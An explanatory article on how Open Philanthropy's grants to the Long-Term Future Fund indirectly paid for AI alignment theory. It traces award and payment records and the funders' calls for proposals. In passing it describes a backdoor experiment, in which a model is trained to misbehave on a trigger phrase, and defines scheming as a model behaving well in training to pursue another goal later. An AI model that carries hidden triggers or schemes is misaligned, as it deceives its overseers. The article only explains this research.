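# Open Philanthropy's indirect funding of alignment theory through the Long-Term Future Fund

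## The two funders and the question of who pays for alignment theory

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a San Francisco grantmaker that directs far more money to AI safety than any other funder, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was much smaller, collected donations from 2017 to 2026 and passed them on, mostly in small grants, to people working on catastrophic risks, chiefly from AI. Both funders paid for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. People in the field often say that small funders such as the LTFF pay for the mathematical and conceptual side of the problem, while Open Philanthropy pays for experiments.

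Open Philanthropy was one of the LTFF's main donors, so some of the money the LTFF gave theorists came indirectly from Open Philanthropy. It is less clear than the usual description suggests how much came this way, or whether anyone at Open Philanthropy intended it.

### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Good Ventures has supplied most of its money since. When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, the organisation said it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

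According to Coefficient Giving, its staff investigate a grant and formally recommend it, and then Good Ventures or another funding partner carries out legal checks and decides whether to pay. Tuna also chairs the board of managers, and Coefficient Giving lists Moskovitz as a member. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and Open Philanthropy disclosed that the foundation would not fund research on the moral status of digital minds, which staff had wanted to explore. A gap in Open Philanthropy's grants can therefore result from a decision by its staff or by the foundation.

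Open Philanthropy's grants tend to be large. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, *Request for Proposals*, it expected to spend about $40 million in five months, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. In late 2024, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* that Open Philanthropy's usual AI safety grant was in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, and concluded that individuals with smaller needs would get nothing there. This is slightly overstated, since the 2025 call accepted requests for small sums to pay for access to AI models and pointed individuals to a separate programme for career development. However, that programme helped people enter the field and did not provide ongoing pay for independent researchers.

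### EA Funds and the Long-Term Future Fund

EA Funds runs four donor-supported funds. It grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity at the centre of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Donors choose a fund, and its managers choose the grants. In its 2023 organisational update, EA Funds reported that the four funds had moved over $35 million the year before. One of them, the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), supports effective altruism community projects, and Open Philanthropy often paid it at the same time as the LTFF.

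The LTFF's managers were part-time by design, because the fund wanted people who spent most of their working lives on the kind of work they were funding, as its last managers explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023, gives the fullest account of how this worked in practice in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023). Managers generally worked three to ten hours a week on the fund. By 2023, most applications were reviewed by only one manager besides Bergal, so a theorist's grant could depend on the judgement of two people.

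The LTFF spent small sums. It made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and 263 grants worth about $9.1 million between March 2022 and March 2023, by Bergal's figures. The number of grants grew nearly eightfold, while the average stayed between $34,000 and $39,000. In total, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each, according to EA Funds. Open Philanthropy expected to spend more than that $35 million on a single call for proposals in 2025.

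The LTFF's money came from individuals and institutions, and EA Funds' *Institutional Funding* names Open Philanthropy as the organisation's largest institutional donor. When Open Philanthropy gave to the LTFF, it was regranting, which means giving money to an intermediary that chooses the final recipients. Bergal joined Open Philanthropy two months after becoming chair of the LTFF and held both positions for more than two years. During that period, Bergal made decisions for the LTFF as a volunteer while also working at Open Philanthropy.

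The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 shaped the relationship between the two funders. It also ended the FTX Future Fund, a large new donor to the same causes. Other funders ran short of money because people who had relied on the Future Fund, or might have applied to it, turned to them just as the funders' own donors had less to give after falls in crypto and technology shares. Bergal recalls more applications, each harder to decide. Open Philanthropy opened a programme for grantees hurt by the collapse.

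The main dates are these:

- 2017: EA Funds starts, with the LTFF among its funds. Open Philanthropy becomes independent of GiveWell.
- February to April 2021: Bergal becomes chair of the LTFF, then joins Open Philanthropy.
- February 2022: Open Philanthropy makes a sizable grant to EA Funds.
- November 2022: The FTX Future Fund collapses.
- Mid-2023: Open Philanthropy offers to match donations to the LTFF and the EAIF two to one, and the organisations begin to separate.
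- December 2023: Donations exhaust the LTFF's share of the match, EA Funds announces.
- November 2025: Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving.
- August 2026: EA Funds announces the closure of the LTFF and launches a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

### Theory, experiment and the work in between

Alignment theory studies how to make AI systems pursue intended goals, mainly through concepts, mathematics and proof. A clear example is the work of Vanessa Kosoy, whom Bergal counts among the LTFF's standout grantees. In the "learning-theoretic agenda", Kosoy aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and machines. Researchers could use such a theory to define exactly what it means for a machine's goals to match a person's. They could then try to prove, without training a model, that a machine trained in a certain way would meet that definition.

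Empirical alignment work studies the same problem mainly through experiments on trained models. Researchers might teach a language model to misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase, put the model through standard safety training, and then enter the phrase again to see whether the bad behaviour has survived. The resulting measurement holds for the models they tested, and they would need more experiments to learn how far it applies to others.

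Much research is both theoretical and experimental. Suppose a model would do something disastrous once in a billion uses. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, so some researchers look for mathematical ways to estimate the probability from the network's internal structure. Devising such a method is theory, but testing whether its estimates beat those from ordinary sampling requires a real network. A related line of work uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to detect shifts inside a network during training. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey that Coefficient Giving paid for, lists the first under theory and the second under interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, though another surveyor could reasonably have swapped them.

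Any figure for spending on theory therefore depends on what counts as theory. A strict count includes only plainly theoretical research such as Kosoy's, while a broad count adds mixed research and the training and events that support theory. The difference can be large because the field is so small. Arb Research estimate that three people work full-time on the learning-theoretic agenda and between one and ten on each of several other theoretical agendas, compared with 50 to 100 on one empirical topic, monitoring concepts inside networks. Reclassifying a few grants of the LTFF's average size could noticeably change the total for theory.

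### The apparent split

The usual description of which funder pays for what seems right at first. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was mostly for experiments on language models, and it set a high bar for conceptual work and for wholly new approaches to aligning superintelligence. The LTFF accepted applications from anyone at any time and said publicly that it was willing to fund unusual projects.

The LTFF's own staff drew a different contrast. In the fund's 2024 case for its own existence, the manager distinguished it by the size of its grants, its speed and its tolerance for unusual or controversial work, and hardly mentioned theory. Theorists may still end up with LTFF funding for practical reasons, since someone working alone on proofs needs little beyond a salary, which makes for a small grant to an individual. If so, the split reflects the grant sizes each funder preferred more than anyone's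 opinion of theory.

According to the LTFF, Open Philanthropy supplied 40 to 45% of the fund's money in 2022, though EA Funds stressed the following year that most of the LTFF's funding had come from others. A theorist with an LTFF grant from that period was therefore partly funded by Good Ventures. The two funders are not cleanly separated in direct funding either, since Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving among the backers of Kosoy's agenda.

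### Three ways to read the money

If a donor gives $100 to a fund and the fund spends $5 of it on theory, the donor has, in accounting terms, given $5 to theory. But that description could badly misrepresent what the donor was trying to do, because the same $5 is compatible with quite different intentions.

The donor may have given the $100 partly so that $5 would reach theorists. Perhaps it thinks theory could matter but does not trust itself to tell good theory from bad, so it relies on the judgement of the fund's managers. This is delegation, in which a funder pays an intermediary partly to support work the funder does not select itself. Alternatively, the donor may have given for the sake of the other $95. The theorists' share is then incidental support, meaning money that reaches a kind of work through an intermediary although the funder did not give it for that purpose. One way to tell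 these apart is to ask what the donor would do if the fund stopped funding theory. A delegating donor would object, give less, or look for another fund, while a donor whose support was incidental would carry on as before.

Abstention means that a funder declines to support a kind of work, directly or through others. To keep the $5 from going to theory, an abstaining donor would have forbidden the fund to use its gift that way or given to a different fund. But even a ban might change nothing. Suppose other donors have also given $100, and the fund plans to spend $10 of its $200 on theory. It can obey the ban by taking the whole $10 from the other donors' money, and every theorist gets the same amount as without the ban. Economists call this fungibility, the degree to which money from one source frees or replaces money from another. It also works against a donor who earmarks money for theory,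 since the fund can move its unrestricted money elsewhere. Showing what a donor intended therefore takes different evidence from showing what its money changed.

If Open Philanthropy was delegating, it would probably have said that the LTFF's managers could judge theorists better than its own staff, or would find good ones its staff had missed. It would probably also have shown some interest, at renewal, in how much theory the fund was supporting. Open Philanthropy has delegated openly elsewhere. Its 2022 Regranting Challenge gave $150 million to other funders, including the Gates Foundation, to make grants in areas where they had greater expertise, as Coefficient Giving describes it.

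General reasons for using an intermediary are weaker evidence. EA Funds suggests that institutions may give through it to find more opportunities, diversify the funding landscape, draw on its managers' knowledge or make up for a shortage of grantmaking staff. Any of these would explain why Open Philanthropy might delegate small grants, but none is specific to theory. If a funder delegates small grants without minding whether they go to theorists or to biosecurity students, its support for theory is incidental.

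If Open Philanthropy supported alignment theory only incidentally, its grants to the Long-Term Future Fund would carry few conditions and be justified by the value of small projects or the health of the community, and there would be no sign that anyone at Open Philanthropy tracked the share going to theory. But a funder that delegated these decisions and kept poor records might leave much the same evidence, so the lack of any sign of tracking only modestly supports the view that the funding was incidental.

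If Open Philanthropy were abstaining from funding alignment theory, it would likely have attached a condition to its LTFF grants that kept the money away from theory, or refused to fund intermediaries known to support it. Its direct grants would likely also include no theory, though that absence alone would prove little. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has pointed out that the organisation turns down the vast majority of what it sees, for many different reasons, and that nobody can tell from a refusal which reason applied. A direct grant to a theorist is much better evidence, and it counts against abstention however the LTFF spent its share.

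## Checking whether Open Philanthropy avoids theory in its direct grants

Open Philanthropy has funded theorists directly, sometimes with large grants. Between 2016 and 2020 it recommended four grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then known mainly for "agent foundations", the mathematics of how a highly reliable reasoning machine would work. In 2022 it recommended two grants to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano that looks for theoretical ways to align machine-learning systems.

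| Year | Recipient | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | One year |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2,652,500 | Two years |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7,703,750 | Two years |
| March 2022 | ARC | $265,000 | Not stated |
| November 2022 | ARC | $1,250,000 | Two years |

The MIRI grants add up to about $14.6 million, more than two-fifths of everything the LTFF ever gave away. All six grants were general support, so the recipients decided how to spend them, and some of the money paid for work other than theory. MIRI had started a second research programme on machine learning in 2016, and it also employed engineers and ran workshops. In 2022, ARC had a team that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became a separate organisation, METR. Only part of the total would strictly count as theory, though probably still several million dollars.

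### Why Open Philanthropy funded MIRI and ARC

Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research from the start. In 2016 it considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, and first carried out an unusually thorough review. MIRI submitted five recent pieces of work. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, shared the reviewing with seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

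The advisers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy summed up their view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Most advisers doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. A draft by Kosoy, one of the five pieces, received very mixed reviews. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would need far more discussion than they had time for, and would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. The review is therefore better evidence of Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research than of the research's quality.

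Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant but still recommended $500,000. It reasoned that few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI, so its own assessment could easily be wrong. If it was wrong, the money might do a great deal of good, because traditional funders were unlikely to provide it. Staff also wanted some researchers in the field to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail, and they credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early. They thought they could defend any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best conveyed their attitude.

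A single reviewer strongly influenced the larger 2017 grant. In Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), staff explained that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of "logical induction", MIRI's new result on logical uncertainty. Their other advisers still left them sceptical on balance, but they were now more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", and they aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

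In 2019 Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the case for and against MIRI much as before, and that the combined judgements of a committee for effective altruism support had set the amount. It gave the same explanation in 2020. The 2020 grant was MIRI's largest to date, and MIRI (2020) expected it and the last instalment of the 2019 grant to cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, and the rest came from Open Philanthropy's main funders.

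Open Philanthropy published much less about ARC. In March 2022 it described ARC's aim as finding alignment strategies that industry could adopt now and that would still work on future machine-learning systems. It used a similar description for the larger grant that November. Both descriptions connect ARC's theory to the systems that companies were already building, the connection the advisers had found missing in MIRI's work. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* page still listed only these two grants.

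### The 2021 and 2025 calls for proposals

Open Philanthropy made the same connection a condition of its 2021 call, which offered up to $1 million each for alignment projects working with deep learning systems. Projects had to fit one of four directions: measuring and forecasting risks, improving the human feedback used in training, interpretability, or making models truthful and honest. A mathematician with a theory of what neural networks learn might have qualified under interpretability, but someone working on a general theory of agents, as Kosoy does, would have struggled to fit any of the four.

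When Open Philanthropy requested comments on a draft, one reader asked whether it might later invite research that applied equally to AI systems not based on deep learning. Open Philanthropy staff replied that they were open to the idea and asked for suggestions. They said they would also consider such proposals within the existing directions, but would judge them by how well they addressed the problems of deep learning.

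According to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), the call led to about $16.6 million in grants. That is more than MIRI received from its four grants combined. Good Ventures names 24 recipients, all at universities or research institutes. Eight worked on truthful and honest AI, seven on human feedback and six on interpretability. Independent researchers were eligible to apply, but none is named.

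The 2025 call, with about $40 million to spend, was broader, covering 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred eight of them as favourites and marked three with a dagger to show that it would hold proposals in them to a high standard. Theoretical work appeared among the starred, daggered and unmarked areas.

One of the starred areas was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. In its detailed guidance, which Coefficient Giving still publishes, Open Philanthropy called this one of its favourite topics for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds. It particularly wanted work that followed up on a study by Wu and Hilton of ARC, the organisation it had funded in 2022. Ideally, applicants would test their methods on events just common enough to measure by ordinary sampling, so that they could check a theoretical estimate against the true frequency.

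In the guidance, staff also invited theoretical study of inductive biases, the tendencies that lead training to one solution when several fit the data equally well. This area had neither a star nor a dagger. A theory of these biases might show how likely training is to produce "scheming", in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Staff wrote that, wherever possible, they preferred to answer questions about current models by experiment rather than by mathematics. But they accepted that experiments alone cannot settle a question about every possible input, and they expected theory to become more necessary as AI systems grew more capable. Applicants had to avoid unrealistic assumptions and check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims.

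Foundational research on agency, the area closest to the work of MIRI and Kosoy, was marked with a dagger. Staff said they "may also be interested" in it, but warned that the topic had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that they might lack the expertise to recognise useful proposals. They gave an almost identical warning about an experimental area, the design of more transparent language models. Staff were therefore cautious about subjects that had attracted more interest than results and that they might not be able to judge, whether theoretical or experimental. They also listed Kosoy's own explanation of the learning-theoretic agenda as an example of the conceptual writing they had in mind.

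Entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence also had a dagger, although Open Philanthropy offered to consider grants of three to six months to plan them. Open Philanthropy doubted that existing techniques would keep working once AI systems could outsmart the people overseeing them, and thought a lasting solution would need "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of how these systems behave. In a footnote to an earlier version, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy staff acknowledged that such research often takes years or decades to become useful, but thought there might still be time. They also said their choice of areas was biased towards what their evaluators knew.

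The call sets out what Open Philanthropy was looking for. How much of the $40 million theorists received is a separate matter.

### What the 2024 count measured

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside analysis from October 2024, sorted grants from Open Philanthropy's public list by type of work. It included grants labelled as addressing risks from advanced AI, except those for policy. It counted $28 million in technical safety grants so far that year, with 68% going to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what models can do or how they behave. The remaining 32%, about $9 million, went to interpretability, robustness, training and everything else. Theory must have received less than that, but the headline figures do not show how much less.

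The writer spent a few hours classifying the grants, most of them by name alone, and said there were definitely errors. This method works poorly for theory. Grants to MIRI and ARC were for "general support", which doesn't describe what the organisation does. Someone who knew the field would recognise the names, but might still not know how the recipient divided the money between theory and other work.

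The year was also unusual because most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for benchmarks. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million. This is about $6 million more than the October count implies for all evaluations, perhaps because the list was incomplete when the writer downloaded it. Combining Berger's figure with the count's full-year projection of $10.8 million for everything else puts evaluations at about 70% of the total. The original percentage therefore looks roughly right for 2024, but it is weak evidence about other years.

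The writer also calculated that spending on everything except evaluations would fall by more than 80%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. That comparison is much less reliable. Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking, estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that it had recommended only about $25 million for technical safety in 2022. The two 2022 figures probably differ mostly because the writer counted everything that was not policy, including programmes that train people to enter the field. Changes in spending on those programmes could account for much of the apparent fall.

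Even an accurate count in dollars would make theory look small, because theory is cheap to fund. Twenty grants of the LTFF's average size would cost about $840,000, or 3% of the $28 million. Because the field is so small, a funder could support a large share of the theorists and still spend most of its money on experiments.

A broad count of Open Philanthropy's direct grants for theory would also include some training. In November 2022 it recommended $1,538,000 for one cohort of the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS) (Good Ventures, *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program*, 2022). Berger credits graduates of MATS and similar programmes with contributions to interpretability and evaluations, so the programme delivered less theory than its name suggests.

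Evidence for 2025 and 2026 is less complete, and an outsider cannot estimate theory's share of direct grants in those years with any confidence. At least some direct support reached abstract theory, because Coefficient Giving backed Kosoy's agenda. Coefficient Giving was also still considering unsolicited proposals in 2026. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* offers trainees the chance to process them and to help write a future call for proposals. But Berger warned in 2025 that the grants database was becoming less accurate, partly because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts only Coefficient Giving's public grants, and its compiler does not know the total of the others.

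### Too few staff and few shared applicants

Some theorists may have gone without direct funding because nobody at Open Philanthropy had time to consider them. In September 2023 Asya Bergal, who was working for both funders, wrote in a personal capacity that Open Philanthropy had only one person working full-time on technical safety grants. It also had no open call for object-level safety work, meaning the research itself rather than training or community building. Bergal cautioned against concluding that a project was poor value just because Open Philanthropy had not funded it.

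Cotra, the one person in question, explained more fully the following month that there had not been time to launch application forms or get to know academics who might work on safety. The three people who had previously run the programme all left for other jobs in 2021. Cotra began making grants in October 2022 and was soon working full-time on requests from people who had lost FTX funding, so normal grantmaking resumed only around the end of January 2023. A second person joined in October 2023. In Open Philanthropy's *AMA* (2023), a public question-and-answer session about hiring, staff added that it was hard to find technical people willing to make grants instead of doing research.

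The shortage of staff helps explain why an independent theorist who needed $40,000 would have had trouble getting it from Open Philanthropy in 2022 or 2023. Assessing a small request from a stranger takes time, and someone with $25 million a year to distribute can use that time to assess a much larger one. But an independent researcher running experiments would have had the same trouble, so the shortage does not explain a preference for experiments.

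Cotra noted that technical safety grants were considerably larger in total in 2022 and 2023 than in the several years before, even though fewer people worked on them. The focus on deep learning had already appeared by August 2021, in a draft call from the earlier, larger team. Cotra's own list of unanswered questions dealt mostly with experimental topics, such as how to judge interpretability methods and how to build models that misbehave in useful ways. Still, Cotra was trying to hire a specialist in one branch of safety research and gave alignment theory as a possible branch, which suggests that Open Philanthropy had not ruled out theory.

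Bergal also estimated that about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. If so, most of them had never asked Open Philanthropy for money through those programmes, and the lack of a direct grant does not show that it rejected them. Some may have known that there was no suitable call, and others may have assumed that Open Philanthropy would not share their view of the problem. One independent researcher, replying to Cotra's post, saw little point in applying for a job there for the latter reason, and described their own view of alignment as close to MIRI's.

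Bergal's estimate cannot show whether theorists were treated differently, because she did not separate them from other applicants. Without an open call for safety research, one would also expect a low overlap whatever Open Philanthropy thought of theory. Testing for bias would require comparing how often theorists and experimenters of similar quality applied and how often each group succeeded, and Bergal's figure includes neither rate.

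### A split that depends on the period and the theory

Open Philanthropy has only partly avoided theory in its direct grants, and the extent has changed over time. From 2016 to 2020 it was a major funder of the best-known theoretical organisation in the field, despite having doubts about that organisation's research. In 2021 it turned towards experiments on neural networks, and the ARC grants are the clearest later exceptions. By 2025 it was openly inviting theorists to apply, provided their work was relevant to real AI systems.

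Staff shortages explain part of the gap in 2022 and 2023, but Open Philanthropy's preference for theory about neural networks over general theories of agents predates the shortages and has outlasted them. Its advisers expressed this preference in 2016, and its 2021 and 2025 calls for proposals both reflect it. The preference was not absolute, since MIRI received millions and Kosoy's agenda later received direct support. The usual description, that Open Philanthropy avoids theory in its direct grants, best fits independent researchers working on abstract theories of agency, who needed small grants and whose proposals Open Philanthropy felt least able to judge.

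## Tracing Open Philanthropy's payments to the fund

Independent theorists who had little chance of a direct grant from Open Philanthropy could still receive its money through the LTFF. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant, and Good Ventures usually paid it. The legal recipient was the charity that housed EA Funds, at first the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and later Effective Ventures, which had a British and an American arm. EA Funds then passed the money to the LTFF or the EAIF, or spent it on running costs. The published grants therefore add up to roughly twice what the LTFF received, or more.

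### The known grants

These are the known grants from Open Philanthropy for the LTFF, the EAIF or the running costs of EA Funds:

| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Programme | Fund served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | $500,000 | Regranting | Community growth | EAIF |
| End of 2021 | $2,583,000 (probably part of the next grant) | Grantmaking | Not stated | LTFF |
| February 2022 | $7,783,000 over two years | Regranting | Community growth | LTFF and EAIF |
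| September 2022 | $4,929,000 | Regranting | Community growth | EAIF |
| August or November 2022 | $573,000 | Operations | Community growth | EA Funds as a whole |
| Early 2023, probably May | $3,150,000 | Regranting, with $150,000 for operations | Community growth | LTFF and EAIF |
| December 2023 | $5,026,513 | Regranting and operations | Community growth | LTFF and EAIF |
| January 2025 | $602,000 | Operations | Capacity building | EA Funds as a whole |

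The eight rows add up to $25.1 million. If the money from the end of 2021 belongs to the February 2022 grant, the true total is $22.6 million. Of that, $5.4 million was for the EAIF alone and $1.2 million was for operations alone. The other $16.0 million came in three grants for both funds, and Open Philanthropy did not publish the LTFF's share of any of them.

The December 2023 grant probably paid out the match that Open Philanthropy had offered that summer, so its split between the LTFF and the EAIF can be estimated. On 21 December, EA Funds announced that the LTFF had used its full $3.5 million of matching money, while the EAIF had reached $1.3 million. That would leave about $227,000 of the grant for operations, or for donations that reached the EAIF later.

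The January 2025 grant is the latest known, but Open Philanthropy may have continued to support operations through CEA. EA Funds later merged with CEA, and the merger announcement, *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, predicted that Open Philanthropy would keep supporting EA Funds' operations through its funding of CEA. A later grant to CEA could therefore include money for processing LTFF grants without mentioning the LTFF. The LTFF would not regrant this money, because the merged organisation kept donations to each fund separate from CEA's budget.

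### What Open Philanthropy said the money was for

The February 2022 grant was meant to increase the impact of effective altruist projects by giving them more access to talent, capital and knowledge, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support*. This describes the EAIF better than the LTFF. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* reproduces the nearly identical wording that Open Philanthropy used for its grant to the EAIF alone four months earlier.

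By 2023 Open Philanthropy was describing the two funds separately. In Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)*, the LTFF's part is for projects to improve the long-term future, and the EAIF's is for those that support the effective altruism community. The grant from earlier that year has the same division. None of the descriptions mentions alignment theory or AI. EA Funds said the grants came with minimal restrictions, so the LTFF's managers could decide how much of the money to spend on theory.

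Every grant with a stated programme came from Open Philanthropy's work on building up the community of people concerned with the long-term future. Open Philanthropy renamed this programme several times, and Good Ventures' *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* uses a later name, "capacity building". A separate AI programme paid for the grants to ARC, so the outside count of Open Philanthropy's technical safety spending would miss anything that theorists received through the LTFF.

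Bergal and Max Daniel, who chaired the EAIF, both worked in the community programme. Their supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of Effective Ventures' British arm and met regularly with the head of EA Funds, Caleb Parikh. EA Funds nevertheless said in August 2023 that Open Philanthropy as an organisation had limited visibility into its activities, although Bergal and Daniel individually saw a great deal.

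### Awards, payments and duplicate listings

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures each published pages for many of the same grants, sometimes with different details. Both list the $7,783,000 grant, for example, so counting both pages would overstate the total by that amount. The $4,929,000 grant is easier to count twice because the two pages name the recipient differently. Open Philanthropy describes it as a grant to Effective Altruism Funds, while Good Ventures' page is titled *Centre for Effective Altruism — Infrastructure Fund Regranting*. Both pages give the same amount and stated use.

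Tax records help to separate awards from payments. Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation*, its tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, lists four payments for the LTFF and the EAIF together:

- $1,500,000 to Effective Ventures' British arm
- $1,650,000 to its American arm
- $650,000 to the British arm
- $2,070,000 to the American arm

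The first two payments add up to exactly $3,150,000, so they are almost certainly the grant from early 2023. The money was divided between two legal entities. Good Ventures marked both payments as being for both funds, so the division doesn't show that each fund received about half. The payment to the American entity was larger by $150,000, the amount that Good Ventures elsewhere says was for operating expenses. Open Philanthropy says only that "some" of the grant was for operations.

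The other two payments total $2,720,000 and do not match any award in the table. They may be the second year of the February 2022 grant, which consisted of two grants over two years. If so, Good Ventures had paid the first $5,063,000 before July 2022, and anyone who treated the payments in the tax return as new awards and added them to the February 2022 grant would count the $2,720,000 twice.

The same return helps to identify the "May 2023 support" that Open Philanthropy mentioned when it described the December 2023 grant. This was very likely the $3,150,000 grant, which Good Ventures had paid by the end of June 2023 and which is the only known award to both funds between February 2022 and December 2023. However, the $2,720,000 in payments could conceivably have been a separate award made in May.

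Operating grants can be mistaken for money the fund regranted. According to Open Philanthropy, the $573,000 grant in 2022 paid mainly for staff who worked on technology and grant logistics, and none of it was for regranting. The grant appears under both August and November 2022. Open Philanthropy described its $602,000 operations grant in 2025 as following its "November 2022 support", which is probably the $573,000 grant. Good Ventures' return for 2022 lists no $573,000 payment to CEA or Effective Ventures, so another funder may have paid it, or Good Ventures may have combined it with another payment.

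EA Funds estimated in 2023 that it needed about $700,000 a year to run its four funds, and Open Philanthropy had covered the whole amount over the previous year. The $573,000 and the $150,000 from early 2023 total $723,000, close to that estimate. As long as Open Philanthropy paid the running costs, EA Funds could pass on every dollar that the public gave to the LTFF. This left more money available for theorists, even though Open Philanthropy's payments did not go to them.

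### The money that arrived at the end of 2021

The LTFF grew quickly in 2021, and in the second half of the year it applied to large institutions for funding so that it could make every grant its managers thought worthwhile. *Long-Term Future Fund*, the report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues on the grants from late 2021, lists end-of-year gifts of $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Bergal expected the fund's grantmaking to outgrow small donations and thought it would mainly rely on larger funders from then on.

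The SFF organises grant rounds for a few wealthy donors. In the second half of 2021, six recommenders estimated how much good each applicant would do with successive amounts of money. The donors then decided how much to rely on each recommender, and could adjust the final amounts. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), the $1,417,000 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and was the largest grant listed. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, was among the recommenders. The process favoured applicants that at least one recommender was excited about, so the grant's size does not show that all six thought highly of the LTFF.

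Tallinn had already given the LTFF $675,000 through the SFF earlier that year, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021*. The two gifts total about $2.1 million, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy contributed.

The year-end gifts total exactly $4,000,000. This suggests that the LTFF was aiming for $4 million and that Open Philanthropy supplied whatever the SFF did not. That would explain why Open Philanthropy gave such an odd amount.

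The $2,583,000 is probably part of the February 2022 award, though this is harder to settle. Subtracting it from $7,783,000 leaves exactly $5,200,000. That round difference is much easier to explain if Open Philanthropy added $5.2 million to the money it had already promised the LTFF, although two unrelated grants could both happen to end in $83,000. When EA Funds described its relationship with Open Philanthropy over the previous two years, it also mentioned the February 2022 grant but not a separate one from the end of 2021.

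The dates are the main reason for doubt. The LTFF said it received the money in 2021, while Open Philanthropy dated the award to February 2022. An award date can differ from the date a funder promises or sends the money, and the LTFF may have used "received" loosely. But a separate grant in December would also fit the LTFF's wording, and neither organisation has said how the two figures are related.

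EA Funds' figures for 2022 provide another check. *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* (Linch and calebp, 2023), an August 2023 fundraising post by Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh, said that Open Philanthropy had provided 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 and 84% of the EAIF's. It put total donations at $7.4 million for the LTFF and $10 million for the EAIF. These figures imply that Open Philanthropy gave the two funds about $11.4 million that year.

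Open Philanthropy's two regranting awards in 2022 total $12.7 million, which is enough to cover that amount. But if the $2,583,000 was part of the February award and EA Funds counted it as 2021 income, only $10.1 million would be left for 2022, which is too little. So if EA Funds did count the money in 2021, it was probably a separate grant.

The matching amounts make the first possibility more likely, but the question remains unsettled. The answer changes the total the LTFF received from Open Philanthropy by about $2.6 million.

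### How much the LTFF depended on Open Philanthropy

Earlier that summer, EA Funds had published a higher figure for 2022 than the fundraising post's 40%. In their report on grants from January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put Open Philanthropy's share of the LTFF's funding at about 45%. Neither document shows the calculation.

The $7.4 million in the fundraising post must include Open Philanthropy's money. If the corresponding $10 million for the EAIF excluded it, Open Philanthropy's 84% share would have been more than $50 million, far more than anything it awarded. For the LTFF, 40% of the $7.4 million is about $3.0 million and 45% is about $3.3 million, a difference of about $370,000, or roughly nine average LTFF grants.

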